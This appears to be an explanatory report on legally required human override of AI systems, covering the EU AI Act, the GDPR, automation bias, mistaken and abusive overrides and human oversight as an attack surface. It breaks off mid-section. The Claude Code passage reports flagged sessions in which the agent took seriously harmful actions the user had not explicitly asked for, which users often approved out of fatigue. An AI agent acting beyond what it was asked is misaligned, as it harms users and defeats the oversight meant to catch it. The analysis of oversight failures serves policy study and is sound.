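# Legally required human override of AI systems as a source of failure and misuse

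## What an override is and which laws require one

An override is a human act that disregards, reverses or replaces an AI system's output, or that halts the system. Lawmakers treat the power to override as a safeguard because it lets a person correct the system's errors. The European Union's AI Act requires this power for the systems it classes as high-risk, and several 2026 proposals would add emergency powers to shut down the most capable models. But a person with the power to override can also use it against a correct output, by mistake or for a bribe.

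Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, complained that too many people see human oversight as a panacea when "it just opens a whole new box of problems", as Andrews reported in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. His concern was that people rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation or distrust a sound one. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that human oversight also "creates a new attack surface", meaning new points at which an attacker can get at an AI operation. Both arguments show that human oversight has failure modes of its own, which a law can make better or worse, but neither shows that overrides do more harm than good.

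### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

High-risk systems include those for hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text consolidated as of 27 July 2026, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the person assigned to oversee the system must have "as appropriate and proportionate", so a given system may not need all five.

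Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to screen applications for housing support. For each application, the system produces a fraud score and recommends whether to pay, refuse or investigate. A caseworker oversees the system.

Under point (a), the caseworker must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to catch anomalies, such as a sudden jump in fraud scores from one district. Under point (b), the caseworker must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. This is a weaker demand than being able to resist that tendency. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that this item is out of place in the list, since automation bias is only one of many psychological factors that affect an overseer, including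 hindsight bias and exhaustion. Under point (c), the caseworker must be able to interpret the output correctly, which would include knowing whether a fraud score of 80 means an 80 per cent chance of fraud or only a high place in a ranking.

Those abilities concern judgement, while point (d) is a power to act on individual outputs. The caseworker must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, the caseworker can change one family's application from "investigate" to "pay", and the system continues with the next application. Point (d) sets no condition on the overseer's reasons or on the quality of the replacement decision, so it covers a caseworker who reverses a recommendation out of spite as well as one who corrects an error.

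Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The drafters did require that this procedure let the system halt in a safe state, one in which it causes no further harm. A stop affects every case at once. If the benefits office halts its screening the day before payments are due, no family is wrongly refused, but possibly no family is paid either. How much of this power an overseer needs depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues compare a factory robot, which might need a stop button or manual control, with a tool that assesses university applications, where it might be enough that the overseer can disregard an output and forward the problem to the provider.

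Article 14 enables the overseer to do all these things and obliges the overseer to do none of them. It also contains no list of acceptable grounds for an override, apart from the general purpose in paragraph 2. (Article 14(5) adds a check by two people for remote biometric identification.)

### Who carries the duties, and from when

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14(3) allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or to do both. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (Article 26(2)). Article 26(3) leaves the deployer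 free to organise its own staff and resources for this.

In the benefits example, a software company decides what the override button does, and the office decides which caseworkers can press it. The company has no say in whom the office appoints, and the office may be unable to check whether a reversal reaches every part of the software. A fault in how their work fits together is easy to miss because each may have done its own part properly.

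Article 26(5) comes closest to imposing a duty to stop, but the duty falls on the organisation rather than on the caseworker who can press the stop button. A deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

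None of these duties applies yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the Official Journal published the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. According to the recitals, the technical standards and the national arrangements for governance and conformity assessment were late. For machinery, the Commission must instead write requirements that reflect the AI Act's into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

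For systems already in use before the starting date, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public benefits office that installs its screening system in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than three years before Article 14 applies. The Omnibus also softened the general duty on AI literacy, which affects overseers. Providers and deployers formerly had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. Article 26(2) still requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

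As of December 2026, there is no record of enforcement. No regulator has fined a company for a stop button that did not work, and no court has ruled on what "effective" oversight under Article 14 means. Anyone studying how mandatory overrides fail therefore has to reason from experiments and older kinds of automation.

### The GDPR and Montana's Right to Compute Act

An older European rule lets the person affected by a decision call for a human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. An organisation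 that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

The two laws also treat the presence of a human differently. Genuine human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Under the AI Act, human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category. It is a requirement for systems in that category, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines. Article 22 may still change. The Commission proposed amending it in a separate omnibus, but the campaign group EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise text among the member states had dropped the amendment. The governments settled their negotiating position only in October 2026, according to White in *EU member states finalize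 Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

In the United States, Montana came close to requiring a way to stop AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), the Right to Compute Act, mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing. As introduced, it would also have required anyone running a critical facility with AI to "ensure the capability to disable" the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Deployers would have had to test a fallback plan for running the facility without the AI and review it every year. The bill's sponsor had evidently thought about the harm a stop can do, because the same section would have required deployers to consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause.

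Legislators then replaced this duty with a requirement for a risk management policy, as the amended text from the Montana Legislature shows. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as a softening of the bill. The section in force, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the deployer to develop a reasonable policy after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan that the deployer has prepared under federal requirements is enough. The operator of a power station may still install an off switch for its AI, but this section does not require one.

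### The steps of an override

The statutes describe an override as a single act, but it takes six steps in the benefits office. Suppose the system has flagged an applicant for fraud because it mistook the salary of another woman with the same name for hers.

1. The caseworker notices that something is wrong with the flag.
2. The caseworker decides what to do about it: clear the flag, ask for more documents, or stop the system because other namesakes may be affected.
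3. The caseworker proves their identity by logging in to an account with the right to change outputs.
4. The caseworker sends a command, here changing "investigate" to "pay".
5. The system changes. The new status has to replace the old one everywhere that matters, including the file from which the office makes payments.
6. The software records who changed what and when. (Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months.)

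The override channel is everything the override passes through, from the information on the caseworker's screen to the login, the interface, the command and the log. Some failures in it are harder for the caseworker to detect than others. If nobody notices the namesake, the wrong flag stands. If the login fails, the caseworker knows it and can telephone someone. A failure at the fifth step is more deceptive, because the caseworker has seen the problem, made the right decision and believes that the applicant will be paid.

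Ditz and colleagues draw a similar process as a data-flow diagram, a standard tool in computer security. The diagram is a general model rather than a description of a particular installation, and it shows how many parties can influence an override before the overseer acts. The AI system sends operating data to the overseer, who passes it to a separate oversight program and receives advice in return. Users send complaints and reports, superiors send instructions, and an outside advisory board supplies guidelines. An override can therefore go wrong because of something that happened elsewhere, such as a false complaint or tampering with the advice.

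The diagram also marks where privileges change. The overseer needs higher privileges than the AI system to intervene on it. These privileges make the override useful as a safeguard, and are also why an overseer's account would be worth stealing.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

An override can pass through all six steps and still be a bad one. Sterz and colleagues take the objective of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must know enough about the situation ("epistemic access"), be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects ("causal power"), be in charge of their own actions ("self-control"), and have intentions that fit the role. In their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for what happens, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility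 plus fitting intentions. They regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires.

The overseer needs to understand well enough what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would cause. Without that knowledge, caseworkers at the benefits office can make two opposite errors. A caseworker who sees only a high fraud score may let the false flag stand. This is a missed override, where a wrong output goes through. Another caseworker, impressed by an applicant's tidy paperwork, may clear a correct flag, which is a mistaken override because it replaces a right output with a wrong one in good faith. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions understanding a system's output but never its input, which is where the error lies in the namesake case. Article 26(4) makes deployers responsible for the relevance of input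 data they control, but a caseworker in an office that meets that duty could still never see the salary record behind the score.

Sterz and colleagues say an overseer has causal power when they have an action available that averts the risk. Some overseers have only what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that malfunctions or an intervention that the workplace ignores by default. For example, the caseworker might correct a recommendation in the screening tool while the payment software keeps using the original. An outsider can deliberately take away the caseworker's power to intervene by locking their account. A stop button arguably also fails to give causal power when the system has no safe state to stop in. Cutting off every tenant's rent money hardly averts the risk, even if the button works perfectly.

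Losing power may also weaken overseers' sense that they understand and influence the situation. In the drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports do not show that anyone oversaw the drone less well, but they suggest that an office should not count on caseworkers to keep feeling answerable for the results if it gives them a button that has no effect.

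**Self-control** is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Similarly, a caseworker who has approved three hundred sound recommendations in a row may approve a bad one without reading it, missing an override they had the knowledge and power to make. Ditz and colleagues add threats as another way to lose self-control. If a fraud ring frightens the caseworker into clearing its applications, the ring is making the choice. An order from above is harder to classify. A caseworker whom the head of the office tells to refuse more applications before an election can still say no, at some risk to their job. Whether that counts as lost self-control or distorted intentions, the override now serves whoever gave the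 order.

**Fitting intentions.** Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseer of a university admission system who deliberately overwrites high rankings for people of colour. The equivalent in the benefits office is a caseworker who refuses applicants with foreign surnames, or who clears the fraud flag on a cousin. These are abusive overrides, in which someone uses the power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. They differ from the other failures because better training, a more reliable button and a less tiring job help a dishonest caseworker as well as an honest one. The dishonest caseworker will know which flags to clear and can be confident that the command will take effect.

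The five abilities in Article 14(4) correspond fairly well to knowledge, power and self-control. For intentions, Sterz and colleagues find "little direct equivalent in the legal text", though they expect the Act's heavy penalties to encourage compliance. Those penalties are aimed at organisations that operate AI systems, not at employees like the caseworker with the cousin. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests or ill intentions from overseeing badly, and expresses the hope that satisfying work will make good intentions more likely. Article 14(2) may provide a legal basis for addressing the problem, because it extends the purpose of oversight to risks that arise under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Corrupt oversight is arguably such misuse, which would mean providers must design the override with corrupt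 overseers in mind. The article can also be read more narrowly, as covering misuse of the AI system but not of the control over it.

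## Why overseers fail to step in when the system is wrong

When a caseworker lets a wrong recommendation through, the most likely cause is automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error that psychologists attribute to this bias. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she refuses an applicant because the system counted a namesake's salary as the applicant's. She makes an error of omission if the system gives a forged payslip a low fraud score and she pays without looking at it. Both are missed overrides, but omissions are probably harder to prevent, because nothing on the screen prompts the caseworker to look.

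### Reliability, workload and effort

As a system becomes more accurate, people have less reason to check it and find it harder to stay alert for the errors that remain. If one recommendation in twenty is wrong, a caseworker who examines every file finds no error in nineteen out of twenty. If the developer cuts the error rate to one in a hundred, the caseworker finds no error in ninety-nine out of a hundred. Skipping the check saves time and nearly always turns out well, and the caseworker may never hear about the cases where it doesn't.

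Workload makes this worse, according to Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School. Overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, Green said in the school's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

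Firmer evidence on the effect of effort comes from a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. An office that lets caseworkers approve with one click but demands a written justification for every change may therefore leave more errors uncorrected, even if it has good reasons for requiring the justification.

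Missed overrides are also hard to count. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure, proposed by Goddard and colleagues in 2012, of how often people abandon their own correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the system. This works in a laboratory, where researchers can ask for people's answers before and after they see the system's. An ordinary office never records what the caseworker would have decided alone, and its log shows the same approval whether the caseworker studied the file or never opened it.

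### Experiments with professionals

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how far radiologists would follow a system they had learned to trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and saw a suggested category for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced readers.

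Part of that gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, since the figures compare readings made with good and bad advice, not readings made with and without advice. The AI was also simulated, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new product, so the experiment measured how they respond to advice they think comes from a machine.

In a smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Some of the markings pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated those scans "unremarkable" in 63.3 per cent of readings without the AI, but in only 23.3 per cent with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3 per cent both with and without the AI. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the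 apparent lack of effect on very experienced readers is tentative, especially as experts in the mammogram study were affected.

A much larger experiment studied discrimination, which Article 14 also expects overseers to prevent. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' earnings depended on how an applicant they had chosen had done.

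About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed its advice as readily as the second group followed the fair AI's. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI discriminated against them.

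The professionals often disregarded the AI's recommendations. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. They did not single out the discriminatory system, however, so a high override rate is poor evidence that overseers are catching errors. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

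Other researchers have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker effects or no effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the United States Military Academy and the general public, and recorded automation bias in no more than 9 per cent of either. Its design could detect only errors of commission, however.

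The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. If so, benefits caseworkers may do better than the laboratory results suggest, because they know the work and are accountable for it. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also doing a familiar task, and many still followed the wrong suggestions. The size of the bias seems to vary too much between settings to assume a figure for an untested office.

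### Approving the actions of an AI agent

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user's permission before each action. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, which it attributed to "approval fatigue". By August 2026, the figure had risen to 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

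Careful users would approve nearly every request if nearly every command were safe, so a high approval rate is not in itself a failure. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with a run of harmless requests wearing down attention.

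An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify making the check the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The testers also had less to lose, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects.

Data from real use is messier but supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had either bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions that control a computer. It also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. An AI model did the grading, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose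 their own settings.

### Loss of skill

An overseer who no longer does the work unaided may lose the ability to see that the machine is wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported signs of this in a 2025 study of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel. The doctors had begun to use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without it, down from 28.4 per cent before.

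The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find this deskilling effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3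 per cent without it. Their final rate did not differ significantly from their first once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That is only mildly reassuring for oversight, because an overseer such as the caseworker works with the system every day and so is more like the Polish doctors.

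### When lawmakers assume too good an overseer

Suppose the benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year and the system gets 500 of them wrong. If we leave out mistaken overrides, which would add errors, an overseer who catches 80 per cent of the system's errors leaves 100, and one who catches 25 per cent leaves 375. Even the weaker overseer removes 125 errors, so the power to override is still useful. The damage comes from what lawmakers and managers do because they expect overseers to catch 80 per cent.

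To see how, suppose also that the caseworkers made 250 errors a year before the office bought the system.

| Arrangement | Errors per year |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the system | 250 |
| System with an overseer who catches 80% | 100 |
| System with an overseer who catches 25% | 375 |
| System without an overseer | 500 |

A legislature that assumes the overseer will catch 80 per cent of the system's errors will allow the system and expect 150 fewer errors a year. If the overseer catches only 25 per cent, there will be 125 more errors a year instead. The office may also have dropped a second check on refusals because it thought the overseer made that check unnecessary.

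The same belief can discourage improvements to the system. If the developer cut the system's errors from 500 to 100, an overseer who caught nothing would leave the office with the same number of errors as one who catches 80 per cent does now. Managers who think their overseer already catches 80 per cent will see little reason to pay for that improvement. The real rate could also be lower than the 25 per cent assumed here. If the caseworkers caught only 13.6 per cent of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, 432 of the 500 would remain.

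### Green's critique and the question of blame

Green made a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), after surveying 41 policies. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that the evidence suggests otherwise. Requiring human oversight then gives governments a false sense of security. A flawed or controversial algorithm looks acceptable because a person is supposed to catch its errors, even though the requirement doesn't fix the flaws.

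Requiring a human override also shifts blame to the person overseeing the system. Green discusses a case in Detroit in which police arrested the wrong man after facial recognition software produced a false match, and officials blamed the human investigators. In the benefits office, the log would show a caseworker's name beside every wrongful refusal. The software company could point out that it had supplied an override button, and the office could point out that it had assigned a trained person to use it. But a caseworker who had two minutes per file and couldn't see the salary record would hardly deserve most of the blame under Sterz and colleagues' account of responsibility.

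The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document how the system performs and build in record-keeping, so a caseworker is not the only safeguard. Green's worry applies better to an exception in Article 6(3), which lets the provider judge that a system in one of the listed fields poses no significant risk. One of the grounds is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that automation bias can still lead people to over-rely on a system that only supports their decision. A provider that relies on this ground uses the human's presence to justify avoiding the high-risk duties, including the duty to design for effective oversight.

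Green proposes moving the main burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The benefits office, for example, would have to test its caseworkers on files with known errors before it bought the system. If they caught 25 per cent, the public would at least know that the choice was between 250 errors and 375.

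ZEW researcher Johannes Walter takes a similar position in a policy brief, recommending human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand (Walter, 2023). If the office followed this literally, it could lose the 125 corrections that a weak overseer still makes. The recommendation is more persuasive as a rule that an office may keep an untested overseer but may not cite that overseer as a reason to adopt the system.

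Green's procedure has drawbacks too. Tests take time, an agency that tests its own system has an interest in passing it, and a public body may approve a popular but faulty system. American policymakers have mostly turned to human review instead. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes it as "quickly becoming the default answer" in the United States, from the White House's national framework to state legislation.

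### Why awareness of the bias may not reduce it

To address automation bias, the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this will achieve much. Psychologists mainly understand automation bias as a problem of attention, and its likely causes include tiredness, workload, screen layout and how accountable the person is for the result. A caseworker who knows about the bias can still be tired or overworked. Some of the more promising measures, such as giving each caseworker fewer files, would reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, so the duty as worded does not cover them.

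The duty also falls on the provider, which has less control over the problem than the deployer. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many files a caseworker handles and how long the shift lasts. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat notification as enough to meet the duty. In the benefits office, that might mean a sentence in the manual or a pop-up that caseworkers get used to closing. They argue that the deployer's duty to appoint competent and supported overseers should also cover automation bias, and that the word "effective" in Article 14 requires measures that actually reduce it.

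A regulator would have trouble proving a breach even on their reading. One wrong approval does not show bias, since a careful person might have made the same mistake. Proof would require examining many decisions, or running an experiment that recreates the office's working conditions. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare the decisions with. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent minimum in a common test, but an overseer or a court could still judge the process fair. They expect regulators to depend on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps to see whether overseers were approving files too quickly.

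Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and cover biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. The most demanding version would test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they think lawmakers and standards bodies would find this too expensive to require for all high-risk systems.

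The GDPR may put pressure on deployers in the meantime. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even where a person had the formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that an office could meet the AI Act's awareness duty and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. If its caseworkers approve whatever the system recommends, their involvement would not exempt the office from that article.

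### Training, interface design and selective review

Defenders of oversight rules can answer that missed overrides are fixable. They would train overseers, redesign the screen and send people only the cases that need human review.

Training that only warns people about the danger has weak support. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also knew that their system might lead them to discriminate. Long experience helped more in the aneurysm and mammogram studies, but a course cannot provide it, and a caseworker who always works with the system may never gain it.

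The results for interface design are more encouraging, although having the system explain itself can backfire. *Trusting the Tool* cites some research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph of fluent reasoning beside a fraud score might only make the caseworker more confident, whereas the salary record and the applicant's date of birth would let them spot the namesake in seconds. Ease of checking is not enough if the overseer does not want to act on what they see. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screens showed how much an applicant's gender had raised or lowered the grade, and the professionals still followed the discriminatory system.

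Another method is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found this technique, a form of "cognitive forcing", also reduces over-reliance. It would probably help preserve caseworkers' skill too, because they keep practising. But they must then assess every file in full, which the office presumably bought the system to avoid.

Selective review is meant to save people's attention for the cases that matter. Anthropic's figures offer some support for this approach, since users approve 97 per cent of single commands but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents to them. Some of those rejections may reflect taste more than errors the users caught, but they suggest that people read requests that are infrequent and substantial. Under the company's new default, an automated check reviews individual commands, and users go back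 to approving them only after the check has blocked several. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody or something has to choose the cases. Suppose a filter at the benefits office selects 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, and these contain 400 of the 500 errors. Caseworkers now have a tenth as many files to check, and errors are far more common among them. If they catch 80 per cent of the errors they see, they correct 320 and leave 180, far fewer than the 375 left by tired caseworkers who look at everything. But even a perfect caseworker would leave the 100 errors that the filter missed, because nobody would open those files.

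## Why overseers overrule systems that were right

Even an overseer who reads every file carefully can do damage by reversing correct outputs. Whether these mistaken overrides outweigh the corrections depends on how well overseers choose which outputs to reverse. Researchers have measured this in courts, hiring offices, hospitals and a child-abuse hotline, mostly before 2025, and the results vary widely by setting.

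### How often an overseer has to be right

Take a decision with only two possible answers, such as paying or refusing a claim. Reversing a wrong output always makes it right, and reversing a right output always makes it wrong. Suppose overseers override a share *o* of all outputs, and the system was wrong in a share *q* of those. The overrides correct a share *oq* of all decisions and spoil a share *o*(1 − *q*), so accuracy changes by:

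*oq* − *o*(1 − *q*) = *o*(2*q* − 1)

Overrides raise accuracy only when *q* exceeds one half, that is, when the system was wrong in most of the cases that overseers reverse.

Suppose the benefits office has a system that is right in 850 of 1,000 decisions, and caseworkers reverse 100 of them.

| How caseworkers choose the 100 outputs | Errors corrected | Errors created | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
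| At random (*q* = 0.15) | 15 | 85 | 78% |
| At the break-even point (*q* = 0.5) | 50 | 50 | 85% |
| With some skill (*q* = 0.6) | 60 | 40 | 87% |

To break even, these caseworkers must override outputs that are more than three times as likely to be wrong as the average output. If the system were 95 per cent accurate, the outputs they override would have to be ten times as likely to be wrong. Accuracy must also fall once the override rate is more than twice the system's error rate. The 85 per cent system makes 150 errors, so caseworkers who override more than 300 of its decisions will reverse more right decisions than wrong ones, even if they find every error.

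The threshold for *q* is higher when there are three or more possible answers, because an overseer can replace one wrong answer with another. A caseworker may correctly reject "investigate" and then choose "refuse" when the applicant should have received the money. If caseworkers choose the right answer in four out of five cases where they reverse a wrong output, *q* has to exceed about 56 per cent.

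Accuracy also counts every error equally, which few people would do in a benefits office. Suppose that wrongly refusing a family does four times as much harm as wrongly paying one. Changing "refuse" to "pay" then prevents four units of harm if the refusal was wrong and causes one unit if it was right. The override is worthwhile when 4*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, which means when *q* exceeds 0.2. For overrides from "pay" to "refuse", the threshold is 0.8. (The threshold is always the cost of the error an override would create, divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of the error it would correct.)

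If a wrongful refusal does 4 units of harm and a wrongful approval does 1, a caseworker who overturns 100 refusals, 30 of which were wrong, corrects 30 errors and makes 70 new ones. That is 40 more errors than the system would have made, but 50 fewer units of harm. Assessing overseers' judgement therefore requires separating those who predict badly from those who care more about one kind of error.

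### Distrust of a system that has erred

People often stop following a tool's recommendations once they have seen it make mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on this tendency, known as algorithm aversion. People rely on a system less when they repeatedly see it make the same mistake, and some prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. People will also knowingly give up accuracy for some control over the output.

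Most of that research concerns forecasts, such as future sales or whether a defendant will return to court. Some error is unavoidable in forecasting, so even an excellent system will give its users reasons to distrust it. Most research on automation bias, by contrast, concerns diagnosis and cockpits, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle find. The same overseer may show both tendencies at different times. A caseworker who trusted the fraud score for a year might see it confuse people with the same name twice in a week, and then begin clearing every flag that rests on salary data. The caseworker would then override the system more often, but a smaller share of those overrides would probably correct an error.

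Judges seem to distrust risk scores more often than they rely on them too much. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal justice, most of it American, and finds frequent overrides and no sign of over-reliance by judges. Some judges barely use the scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) notes that judges in Virginia differed widely in their attitudes to risk assessment, how well they understood it and how closely they followed it. When a judge departs from a score's recommendation without ever looking at the score, the decision is recorded as an override, but it is only as good as the judge's unaided judgement.

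### Information that the system lacks

The best reason to overrule a system is to have information that the system lacks, which economists call "private information". *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) defends override power on this ground, since a recommendation may be unreliable because the data contain an error or the case is unusual. But overseers who have private information don't necessarily use it well, as a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city shows.

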